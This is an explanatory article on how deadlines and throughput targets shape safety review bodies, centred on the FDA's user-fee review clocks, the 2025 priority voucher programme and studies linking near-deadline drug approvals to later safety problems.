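# How throughput and speed targets shape the behaviour of safety review bodies

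## What speed targets are and how they can change a review

Many products, projects and inventions need approval from a review body before they go ahead. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines, the Patent and Trademark Office examines inventions, and other federal agencies review new chemicals, nuclear reactors and the environmental effects of large projects. More recently, government institutes and independent organisations have begun to test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Each body must decide how long to spend on a case, and most are under some pressure to be quick.

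A speed target is any rule or measure that rewards a review body for deciding sooner or deciding more cases. The most familiar kind is the deadline, which *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) defines as a target time for a decision combined with a penalty for missing it. A deadline for a single case runs on a review clock, the period from a defined start within which the body should decide. Many clocks allow a clock stop, a pause that usually lasts until the applicant supplies missing information.

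Other targets apply to the individual reviewer. An output quota is the amount of work a reviewer must complete in a period to earn a satisfactory rating, and a time allocation is the number of hours credited for one case. The two are nearly equivalent, since a reviewer who works 80 hours a fortnight and gets credit for 20 hours per file has a quota of four files a fortnight. A backlog goal commits a whole office to reducing the number of waiting cases below a set level by a set date. A page limit caps the length of the written review, on the theory that a shorter document takes less time to write.

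A target with no penalty behind it may change very little. England and Wales both had a target for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but only England included it in published ratings that could embarrass a service and lead to its chief executive losing their job. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that England was the only UK country to meet the target. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the rate in Wales stayed at about 50% from 2001 to 2004.

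### Two errors and the cost of delay

A reviewer can err by approving something that fails the standard (a false approval) or by refusing or holding back something that meets it (a false rejection). Delay also does harm, because even a correct decision does less good when it comes late. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, lists some harms of slow agencies: known hazards stay in place, companies cannot plan, and the public loses confidence in the process.

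The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, weighed these losses in *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978). It was generally wary of statutory time limits because they disturb an agency's priorities and let outsiders impose their own by threatening to sue. It made an exception for some licensing and clearance decisions, where delay deprives both the applicant and the public of a substantial benefit. Even then, it wanted agencies to be able to miss the limit when cases surged or one was unusually complex, as long as they explained why.

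An invented example shows how reducing one loss can increase another. Suppose that 10 of every 100 files that reach an office are bad. A reviewer who spends 20 hours on each file catches 8 of the 10, and one who spends 10 hours on each catches 6. The office has 2,000 hours of reviewing time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that it never rejects a good file.

| | 20 hours per file | 10 hours per file |
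|---|---|---|
| Files decided | 100 | 200 |
| Good files approved | 90 | 180 |
| Bad files caught | 8 | 12 |
| False approvals | 2 | 8 |

Output doubles while false approvals quadruple. Part of that rise comes from handling more files, but the share of bad files among all approvals also roughly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%. The faster office approves 90 more good files and 6 more bad ones, so the change is worth making if one false approval does less than 15 times the harm of leaving one good file in the queue. That may well be true for a minor consumer product, but it almost certainly isn't for a reactor design.

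### What happens when time runs out

The table leaves out the 100 files that the slower office never reached. What happens to them depends on the default outcome, the rule that applies when the reviewer runs out of time. If products stay off the market until the office approves them, the 10 bad products in the queue do no harm, but the 90 good ones are kept off the market too. If products may go on sale unless the office objects in time, all 10 bad ones can be sold. The slower office then lets 12 bad products out of 200 onto the market, and the faster one lets 8 through. Halving the time per file therefore makes the public less safe under the first rule and safer under the second.

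The same logic applies to a single unfinished review. A shortage of time leads to false approvals if silence means approval, and to false rejections and delay if silence means refusal or further waiting. Some statutes set the default explicitly. In a later recommendation on rulemaking, ACUS described legislative "hammers", which make a proposed rule or some other policy change take effect automatically when the deadline expires.

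More often, the burden of proof sets the default. A reviewer who must find and document a reason to refuse will tend to approve when the search is incomplete, while one who may demand more evidence can send the file back. Carpenter and colleagues note that when the FDA rejects a drug before the deadline, it often just returns the work to the company, at much less risk to the agency's reputation. If a developer has already fixed an AI model's release date, an evaluator's unfinished tests may mean only that the model is released with less testing.

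### Why speed tends to win inside an organisation

A manager can easily see how late each case is, but a false approval may surface only after years of use, and even then it may be unclear whether a more careful review would have caught the fault. Carpenter and colleagues base their account of deadlines on this difference. If an agency's budget depends on meeting a deadline, the punishment for lateness is certain, measurable and quick, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to develop, if it develops at all. An agency that cares about both its budget and its reputation for accuracy therefore has reason to protect the budget first.

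However, some false approvals become public disasters, and an agency that fears one has a reason to keep waiting. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained mainly that it was slow to approve drugs that it eventually approved. A deadline can correct too much caution as well as cause too much haste, and the visibility argument alone doesn't show which problem a given agency has.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a more general economic model, in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In a factory that can count output but cannot easily judge its quality, paying by the piece may raise volume at the expense of quality. A reward makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention away from unrewarded tasks.

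Their sharpest result concerns a contractor remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail. Pay is *αx* + *β*, where *x* is measured timeliness, *β* is a fixed fee and *α* is the strength of the bonus. The contractor spends effort *t*₁ on care and *t*₂ on timeliness, and only the total effort matters to the contractor. Even without a bonus, the contractor willingly works up to some total level of effort. The job is worthless to the homeowner if *t*₁ is zero.

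If *α* rises even slightly above zero, every hour the contractor moves from care to timeliness raises their pay and takes no extra effort. The time spent on care, *t*₁, therefore falls to zero and the job is worthless. With *α* at zero, the contractor has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best contract is therefore a flat fee, even though the homeowner could have measured and rewarded punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts, where buyers can specify and check quality, commonly do.

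For a review body, the decision date plays the part of punctuality. Care corresponds to review depth: how much searching, testing, consultation and checking goes into one decision. The all-or-nothing result rests on strong assumptions, above all that an hour spent on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour spent on the other. In a looser version of the model, for a given level of risk and noise in the measurement, the best bonus rises with

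*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, *C*₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is the rate at which further effort on the unmeasured task becomes harder. The bonus should shrink when the tasks compete for the same hours, which makes *C*₁₂ positive, and grow when work on one makes the other easier, which makes *C*₁₂ negative. For example, a reviewer who sorts a file properly on the first day may both finish sooner and search better, so a speed target that encouraged only that habit would do no damage.

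The model also implies ways to keep a speed target. An employer can reward speed more safely if it measures quality better, and it can sometimes assign measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, explain why legislators still impose deadlines. Congress delegates decisions to agencies because the agencies know more, so it can rarely specify the content of a decision in advance, but it can set the date. According to Wu's summary of their data on federal rulemaking, about 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and agencies finished on average 386 days late.

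Deadlines sped agencies up modestly, but they had side effects. Gersen and O'Connell argue that, because resources are limited, a deadline moves staff and money away from work without one. They also found an association between deadlines and "interim final" rules, which depart from the usual practice of giving notice and taking public comments first. Many courts excuse an agency that skips required procedures when a statutory deadline applies, so a deadline can reduce consultation with court approval. Gersen and O'Connell also credit deadlines with making reluctant agencies take useful action. Their figures cover the making of general rules, which is slower and more varied work than deciding applications, so the effects may differ in size at a drug or patent office.

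### How review bodies respond

Speed targets are meant to produce real gains in efficiency, and sometimes they do. The English National Health Service (NHS) became a good deal more efficient in the early 2000s, when it published hospitals' results against waiting-time targets and put managers' jobs at risk. Bevan and Hood report that the number of patients in England waiting more than 12 months for a first planned hospital admission fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005. Auditors who made spot checks at 55 NHS organisations found reporting errors, but none large enough to overturn the national trend.

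A body can also hire more reviewers, as the FDA did with the industry fees that came with its deadlines. Without new money, the extra hours have to come from other work. Eye clinics in Bristol met a target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients were thought to have lost their vision over two years.

The response to a speed target that matters most for safety is a shallower review, in which the reviewer searches less, asks fewer questions or consults fewer colleagues. It is also the hardest response to observe from outside, because a shallow review and a thorough one can end in the same one-word decision.

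Bunching, an unusual concentration of decisions just before a deadline or the end of a period, is easier to detect. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how a threshold draws performance towards it from both sides, because slow units hurry to get under the limit and quick ones lose their reason to stay well inside it. If next year's target depends on this year's results, managers also have a reason not to do too well. The paper gives the example of Soviet factory directors, who learned to fulfil 105% of the plan but never 125%.

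When a quota counts every case equally, a reviewer benefits from taking the easy files and leaving the hard ones. Other performance measures carry the same risk. For example, New York State began publishing death rates for heart surgery in 1989, and research cited by Bevan and Hamblin found that such reporting gives hospitals and surgeons a reason to decline the most difficult patients.

The last response is to change when the clock starts or stops. When English family doctors had to offer every patient an appointment within two working days, many practices stopped taking bookings further ahead than that, so a patient who wanted an appointment next week had to ring again then. Bevan and Hood report a survey in which 30% of patients said their practice did not let them book three or more working days in advance. A review body can do something similar by refusing to accept an application as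 complete, by asking a question that stops the clock, or by encouraging the applicant to withdraw and resubmit.

A body that responds in any of these ways can still report that it met its target. Bevan and Hood argue that a reader of such a report cannot tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured work has suffered, whether the body has met the target as written but defeated its purpose, or whether someone has manipulated the figures.

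### How researchers detect the effects

Researchers rarely know which of an agency's decisions were wrong, so they look for indirect signs. One sign is bunching, a spike in the number of decisions made at the deadline. Researchers use the rest of the distribution to estimate how long decisions would have taken without the deadline. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, did this for English emergency departments, which had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all patients within four hours. They found a very large spike at four hours and estimated that the target had cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes.

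A spike shows that the target changed the timing of decisions, but not that it made them worse. To estimate the effect on care, Gruber and colleagues had to assume that doctors had not selected healthier or sicker patients to hurry through, which they checked against the patient characteristics in their data. On that assumption, the target distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people, some of them apparently only to meet the target. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients, and further analysis suggested that the shorter wait was the cause. The result shows that distorted decisions do not necessarily mean net harm, but it does not justify haste in general, because delay can kill in emergency medicine. The method also takes the organisation's staff and systems as given, so it misses any effect the target had on them.

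A second method follows one reviewer as the time allowed per case changes. At the US patent office, for instance, a promotion brings fewer hours per case. Comparing reviewers with themselves prevents lasting differences in strictness from affecting the result. The method alone cannot separate the effect of having less time from the effects of other things that change at the same time, such as experience or supervision. If the approval rate rises, researchers also cannot tell from that alone whether the extra approvals or the earlier refusals were mistakes.

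The third method uses later outcomes as stand-ins for error. Carpenter and colleagues counted safety withdrawals, new warnings and safety alerts for drugs after approval, and compared drugs approved just before a deadline with the rest. These events are a noisy measure of review quality. Faults are more likely to appear in a widely used product, some harms were unforeseeable however long the review took, and difficult cases may be more likely to run up to the deadline. The method also captures only mistaken approvals, not mistaken rejections. Carpenter and colleagues left unapproved drugs out of their sample, partly because the FDA did not supply consistent data on them, and a drug that never reaches patients has no record of use that could show it was wrongly rejected.

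## Review deadlines and user fees at the US drug regulator

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. Drug companies and patients' groups wanted quicker decisions. Carpenter and colleagues describe the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 as a bargain between these groups, the agency and Congress. Companies would pay fees when they applied to sell a drug, the FDA would use the money to hire reviewers, and it would commit to deciding 90% of applications on time.

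Congress has to renew the law every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the drug industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out the goals for the next five years. The current letter, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, notes that Congress requires these talks and that other members of the public take part. Drug companies therefore have a say in how long reviews of their products may last.

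### The clocks and what counts as on time

The original terms gave the FDA six months to decide on a priority drug, meaning one that would significantly improve on existing treatments, and 12 months for a standard one. The 1997 renewal cut the standard clock to 10 months and left the priority clock at six, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*

To meet a review goal, the FDA has to act on an application but doesn't have to approve it. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year counts approvals, refusals in the form of "complete response" letters, and withdrawals by the company as actions. After a refusal, the company can fix the problems and resubmit, which gives the FDA a new goal of acting within two or six months. A drug can therefore go through years of review and resubmission while the FDA meets its goal every time.

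A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. A reviewer who is still unsure as the review deadline approaches can approve the drug anyway, refuse and send the application back to the company, or miss the deadline, and only missing the deadline counts against the FDA's record.

A single late decision mainly harms the agency's reputation. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches. He and a colleague had also built a mathematical model in which doubling the penalty for lateness could increase the error fourfold or more. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason to keep such penalties mild.

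Repeated lateness would put more at risk, because the FDA needs Congress to keep renewing the fees. In the 2000 fiscal year, fees covered $86 million of the $187 million that the agency's drug centre spent on reviewing new drug applications, according to *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department. The consumer group Public Citizen responded to the study by arguing that the fees themselves tilt the FDA towards industry, and that only a fully government-funded agency could be independent enough.

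### Where time runs short in a review

The Inspector General's study described the review process in the early 2000s. The deadline was counted from the day the application arrived, and the FDA had 60 days to decide whether the application was complete enough to review. It assigned the full team only after that decision, so the team had about four months left to finish a priority review.

A physician, a pharmacologist, a statistician and a chemist each examined their part of the application, asked the company for anything missing and wrote up their findings. A second reviewer in the same discipline checked each reviewer's work. Inspectors visited the factories and sometimes a sample of the clinics that had run the trials. Companies also kept amending their applications during the review, submitting an average of 38 amendments for each of the 15 drugs with a new active ingredient that the drug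 centre approved in the 2001 fiscal year.

The FDA could then take the application to an advisory committee of outside scientists, sometimes joined by patient, consumer and industry representatives. The committee usually met in public and held a non-binding vote on what the agency should do. These meetings were optional and took time to arrange. The drug centre held 40 meetings on new drug applications in 1998 and 23 in 2001. Part of the fall was due to companies submitting fewer applications, but FDA managers also told the inspectors that they had little time to hold meetings.

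Time ran short again when the FDA and the company negotiated the label, which tells doctors the drug's uses, doses and dangers. Much of this work has to wait until the reviewers know what they think of the drug. Even so, the inspectors found the negotiations badly compressed. For those 15 drugs, 27% of the amendments to the label arrived in the last 14 days. A rushed label can be a safety problem even if the decision to approve was right. Carpenter and colleagues, who linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems later, suspect that the problems arise in this last stage.

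Finally, the division director or a more senior official read the reviews and made the decision.

### The 2003 survey of reviewers

The inspectors also surveyed the drug centre's reviewers and division directors about the effects of the deadlines. Among those who had worked at the FDA for at least five years, 40% said the process had become worse at allowing in-depth, science-based reviews, mostly for lack of time. Fifty-eight percent of respondents said six months was too short for a priority review, and 25% said 10 months was too short for a standard one.

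Only about 47% of the staff (401 people) replied, and unhappy reviewers may have been more likely to reply. That could inflate all of these percentages, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between 58% and 25%, since the same people judged both deadlines. The gap suggests that reviewers objected to the time allowed for priority reviews and not just to having a deadline.

The survey also suggests how time pressure might affect decisions. In it, 21% of respondents said that their workplace allowed differing scientific opinions to a small extent or not at all, and the inspectors thought that reviewers might hesitate to start a dispute that would slow a review. More respondents were confident in the FDA's judgements of whether drugs worked (78%) than of whether they were safe (64%).

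None of this shows that the FDA approved drugs it should have refused. The inspectors did not examine the scientific merit of any decision, and reviewers said in interviews that they did not think they were ignoring important data to meet the goals. The deadlines even improved communication within review teams. Team members from different disciplines used to work on an application one after another, but the deadlines gave them a reason to work on it at the same time, so they talked to each other more. In the terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort on speed made careful work easier in this case.

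The inspectors suggested that the FDA consider allowing another month or two for standard reviews and for any review that used an advisory committee.

### What patients and companies gained

By 2002 the fees had paid for about 700 extra employees at the drug centre, on top of 750 whom Congress funded directly. The median time to approve a standard drug with a new active ingredient fell from 27 months in 1993 to 19 months in 2001. The 2001 figure is much longer than the 10-month review deadline because it includes repeat reviews and the time companies spent revising their applications. Since the money and the deadlines arrived together, the fall does not show how much each contributed.

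Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) made the best-known attempt to weigh these gains against the harm, in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. They used drug sales, review times and withdrawal dates to estimate what earlier access was worth to companies and consumers, then converted the total into life-years. They estimated a gain of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years from earlier access and a loss of at most about 56,000 from unsafe drugs.

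Dividing the economic gain by the life-years gives $100,000 per life-year at both ends of the range, so the health gain is the economic gain converted into life-years, not a direct count. That gain includes drug companies' profits. The table separates companies from consumers and applies the same rate to consumers alone.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to drug companies | $7 billion | $11 billion |
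| Gain to consumers | $7 billion | $20 billion |
| Combined gain | $14 billion | $31 billion |
| Combined gain in life-years | 140,000 | 310,000 |
| Consumers' gain alone in life-years | 70,000 | 200,000 |

Excluding company profits, the low estimate of the gain is only slightly above the 56,000 life-years that may have been lost. In a separate paper summarising the same law's effects, Philipson and Sun also report a narrow margin under the most pessimistic estimates, with a gain of at least $18 billion and a safety cost of at most $16.6 billion.

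The estimated loss is probably too high in one respect. Philipson and colleagues call it an extreme upper bound because it attributes to the law every safety withdrawal among drugs submitted in its first ten years and assumes that those drugs helped nobody. According to FDA figures reproduced by the Inspector General, withdrawals rose only slightly, from 2.5% of new active ingredients received in the 1983–1992 fiscal years to 2.8% of those received in 1993–2002. If the old rate would have continued without the law, the law caused only about a tenth of the later withdrawals, and the estimated loss falls to roughly 6,000 life-years. This estimate is crude because it treats every withdrawal as equally harmful and there had been little time for safety problems with the newest drugs to emerge when the FDA did its count.

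The estimated loss may also be too low, because it covers only drugs that companies withdrew. It excludes drugs that stayed on sale but had poor labels or did not work. If such a drug sold well, the method would count it as a gain, because it infers a drug's value from its sales.

The law probably did more good than harm, at least in its first decade. But that estimate covers the whole law, including the new staff, and the same number of reviewers with slightly longer deadlines might have done even better.

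### How the 2012 renewal changed the clock

The 2012 renewal gave the FDA about two more months to review drugs with a new active ingredient and new biological products, such as vaccines and antibodies. The official goals stayed at six and 10 months, but for these products the FDA now counts from the end of the 60-day filing period instead of from the day the application arrives. That gives it about eight months from arrival for a priority drug and 12 for a standard one. Nine years earlier, the Inspector General had suggested adding two months to standard reviews. For other applications, such as those for a new version of an existing drug, the FDA still counts from the day of arrival.

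The renewal also added two scheduled discussions with the company. Around the middle of the review, the FDA tells the company about any serious problems so far, and at a late-cycle meeting the two sides go through the remaining issues. The discussions are meant to raise problems while there is still time to solve them, and so reduce refusals that one more analysis might have prevented.

If the redesigned process works, more drugs should win approval in the first round. Preliminary FDA figures for all new applications filed in fiscal year 2024 show first-round approval rates of 76% for priority drugs and 68% for standard ones. But those figures include applications outside the redesigned process, and a high rate may mean either that companies fixed problems in time or that reviewers let some problems pass.

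### Timeliness after the 2025 staff cuts

The FDA lost staff in 2025, but its official record on meeting deadlines has barely declined. It met all 10 of its review goals for applications from the 2024 fiscal year, many of which were due for decision in 2025. In the group that includes new active ingredients and biological products, it decided 38 of 40 priority applications on time, and 27 of the 29 standard ones that had either received a decision or passed their deadline.

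For applications from the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA was meeting eight of 10 goals by the end of September 2025. Each of the two shortfalls came from a single late decision in a very small group, so they are less serious than they look. The good results are not very informative either. The 100% score for standard drugs with new active ingredients and new biological products is based on only four decisions out of 30 applications. The FDA has about 12 months from arrival to decide on these applications, so hardly any from that year could have been late yet. Any effect of the staff cuts will be clear only in later reports.

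The FDA does less well on its procedural goals, such as scheduling meetings with companies and answering their questions. It met 25 of 32 for the 2024 fiscal year. Some important work, including monitoring drugs already on sale, has no goal. The FDA could not spend fee money on that monitoring until the 2002 renewal. Cuts to work without a goal would not affect the FDA's score on the review goals.

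### Vouchers for a decision in one to two months

In June 2025, the FDA's then commissioner, Marty Makary, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a much faster review route for a few chosen products. The FDA promised these products a decision within one to two months of filing and left its standard review deadlines unchanged. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, which included responding to a public health crisis, making medicines more affordable and moving production to the United States.

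McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, describes how the program's reviews worked. Companies could submit their data in stages and had closer contact with FDA staff. The review team wrote an independent recommendation, which a multidisciplinary council then discussed with senior leaders. The relevant FDA centre made the final decision under the same legal standards as for any other drug.

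By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. If those drugs work as well as their trials suggest, that is a large benefit to patients. The approvals are weaker evidence that two months is enough for a typical application, because some vouchers went to cases that were probably easier to decide than most. One approval was for a higher dose of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug already on sale, and FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists a voucher that the agency awarded because of strong results from a late-stage trial.

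The FDA also reserved the right to take longer than the target if an application was incomplete, complex or scientifically uncertain. Public Citizen acknowledged this but still called the timelines "unnecessarily and dangerously short". In January 2026, Reuters reported that the agency had delayed two of the reviews, for Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield and Disc Medicine's blood-disorder drug bitopertin. These delays are mildly reassuring because they suggest that the promised date did not always force a decision.

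The complaints from staff were more worrying. Unnamed officials told the Associated Press that the programme might be illegal and that reviewers had heard they could skip critical steps, according to *This Week at FDA*, a news column from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The official rules don't resolve these concerns, since a review can apply the usual legal standard with less checking. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, objected to the timeline itself, calling it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as RAPS reported in *DIA*.

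Other critics worried less about speed than about who controlled the decisions. Al-Faruque (2025), in *This Week*, reported staff fears that the vouchers were becoming political. Richard Pazdur, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, said that the firewall between political appointees and review decisions had been breached (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*). The programme also faced questions about whether it favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering their prices. Political influence or favouritism would make a review less trustworthy at any speed, so it would be hard to attribute any later safety problem with a voucher drug to faster review alone.

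The programme may already be over. Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that the FDA had shelved it and had awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May. Liu (2026) gave a similar account the same day in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. HHS disputes this and says the pilot is continuing while the FDA considers comments from a public hearing in June. According to Reuters, however, the FDA's career scientists again control the timelines for the nine drugs still in the programme.

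### The renewal due in 2027

The current user-fee law expires in September 2027. The FDA and the industry negotiated from November 2025, and in August 2026 the agency published the proposed commitment letter for the 2028–2032 fiscal years. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that the goals for reviewing new drugs would stay the same. *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary by BIO, the biotechnology trade association that helped negotiate the deal, also says the deal retains the review timelines.

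If a factory inspection turns up a fault late in the review, the FDA may have to refuse the drug, and the company then has to resubmit and wait through another cycle. Under the proposal, the company could ask for a meeting about its repairs, and the FDA could extend the deadline once, by three months. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the aim as settling such problems within the first review. The extension would give reviewers an alternative to approving the drug hastily or refusing it unnecessarily.

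The letter also proposes an outside assessment of first-round reviews, starting in fiscal year 2028. The assessors would look at the timing of approvals and refusals, the reasons for them, and how well the FDA communicated with companies. Their findings could help explain the first-round approval rates, but the assessment's stated purpose is to reduce avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extensions. That purpose does not include reducing mistaken approvals, so the assessment could speed up reviews without checking whether they are accurate.

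Staffing may matter more than any of these changes. The proposal would set aside money to return the user-fee programme to its 2025 staffing level, adjusted for staff the government had dismissed. The *Weekly Checkup*, published by the Washington policy group American Action Forum, warns that staff turnover could become a central risk because the promises in the letter depend on experienced reviewers, statisticians and inspectors. If the FDA cannot replace the people it lost, those who remain will have to meet the same deadlines with less time for each application.

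## Whether drugs approved near a deadline prove less safe

If a deadline makes the FDA rush some reviews, the drugs it approves just before the deadline should have more safety problems later than other drugs. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has tested this prediction twice with different co-authors. FDA economists disputed the findings both times.

### The 2008 study and its corrections

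Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared new drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. They checked whether each drug was withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black-box" warning, the most prominent warning on an American drug label. They found these severe problems in 14% of the 97 near-deadline drugs and 3% of the 216 others. The near-deadline group included Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

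Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug evaluation director, replied that the deadlines were only guidelines and that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the official in charge of new drug reviews had authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary. But he had not done so until that year, and the drugs in the study dated from 2005 or earlier.

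The FDA also said it could not reproduce the figures. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports. Carpenter's team had put fewer than a third in that group. Repeat reviews may explain part of the gap. A drug that the FDA refuses and then reconsiders gets a new deadline, and the FDA may have been counting those deadlines too.

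A few months later Carpenter published corrected figures, along with his raw data and a 151-page memo. He admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings but said that many were also missing from the FDA's records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new rates as 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others.

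Those percentages correspond to about 13 problem drugs approved near the deadline and 11 approved at other times. The original figures correspond to about 14 and 7, so the corrections mostly affected the comparison group and cut the difference in rates from more than fourfold to threefold. At the comparison group's 5% rate, about four of the 88 near-deadline drugs would have had problems, so the dispute is over roughly nine extra problem drugs in 13 years. Reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the result considerably.

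### How deadlines changed the timing of approvals

The larger 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues separates the effect on timing from the effect on safety. The timing analysis covers 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the approval rate, the chance that a drug still waiting for approval receives it that month.

For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the reported approval rate was about eight times higher in month six than in month four. The rate was still high in month seven, so some approvals seem to have come slightly late. By month eight it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak.

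In every month, the published figure for drugs under the deadline is the reciprocal of the figure for earlier drugs (17.5 and 0.057 in month six, for example), so each figure seems to compare the two periods in the same month, not one month with another. On that reading, a priority drug in its sixth month was about 17 times as likely to be approved under the deadline as before it, while a drug in its fourth month was only about twice as likely. On either reading, approvals bunched heavily around the deadline.

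Standard drugs are a better test because their deadline moved from 12 months to 10 in 1997. The table shows Carpenter and colleagues' relative approval rates for three months of the review.

| | Month 10 | Month 12 | Month 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month deadline | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| 10-month deadline | 7.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The peak in approvals moved two months earlier when the deadline did. The deadline change is the most likely cause, since nothing about the drugs themselves would have made them ready for approval in month 10 instead of month 12. The fall after the deadline is less clear under the 10-month rule. The approval rate in the next two months was about half the peak, but the difference was not statistically significant.

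### Safety problems in the 2012 study

Carpenter and colleagues analysed the safety of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, again comparing those approved in the last two months before the deadline with those approved at other times. Their model controlled for the disease each drug treated, the year of application, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's record of past approvals. The ranges below are calculated from the standard errors in the study.

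| Problem after approval | Near deadline compared with other times | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | Odds ratio 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds ratio 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | About 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Some form of the drug discontinued | Odds ratio 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of drugs approved at other times later receive a black-box warning, their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 3.27 gives odds of 0.172 for drugs approved near a deadline, which is a risk of about 15%. The risk roughly triples, so the odds ratio slightly overstates the change in risk here. The 5% and 15% figures are close to the corrected percentages from the 2008 study.

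The ratio for withdrawals is far less certain, because few drugs are later withdrawn for safety reasons. Suppose that 2% of drugs approved at other times are withdrawn for this reason. An odds ratio of 6.92 would then mean a risk of about 12% for drugs approved near the deadline, with a 95% range of 3% to 39%. The data therefore suggest that near-deadline drugs were withdrawn more often, but give almost no idea how much more often.

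The range for discontinued forms of a drug includes 1, which would mean no difference. This measure also has the weakest connection to safety, since companies often drop a tablet or an injection because it sells badly.

Carpenter and colleagues ran several other comparisons. Some matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. Others compared them with drugs approved at the same point in a review before 1992, when no deadline applied. The pre-1992 comparison is especially useful because it accounts for any risk that comes from reaching a given month of review, such as the twelfth, rather than from the deadline. The size of the effect varied, but no check produced a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

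They also looked for steps that reviewers might have skipped. In a sample of drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those reviewed under deadlines were significantly less likely to have gone before an advisory committee. This matters for safety partly because committees examine the drug's label. Committees discussed the label at all 26 of the new-drug meetings that the researchers sampled from 2008, and only two of those discussions were cursory.

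Within the deadline period, near-deadline drugs also seemed less likely than others to have had a committee meeting, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. Arranging a meeting takes time and may delay an approval past the deadline. If so, the drugs that missed the deadline would have had more meetings even if nobody had cancelled one to save time.

### The reply from FDA economists

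In *Time Enough for Safety*, the main rebuttal to the 2012 study, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 study's data contained several clear errors and that its analysis left out obvious confounding variables (factors that could affect both when the FDA approves a drug and how safe the drug proves). When they corrected the data and added such variables, the link between time pressure and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

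This shows the result is fragile, but it doesn't show that deadlines have no effect. The 95% range for black-box warnings began at 1.2 in the original analysis, so a modest fall in the estimate would make it statistically insignificant. An effect large enough to matter could remain after the correction but be too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The three economists and two colleagues later used an internal FDA database for a separate analysis, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). It covered 219 drugs that companies submitted from November 1997 onwards and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had come off the market for safety reasons and 30 had received a new black-box warning. The researchers found no association between these events and either approval timing or clinical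 trial size.

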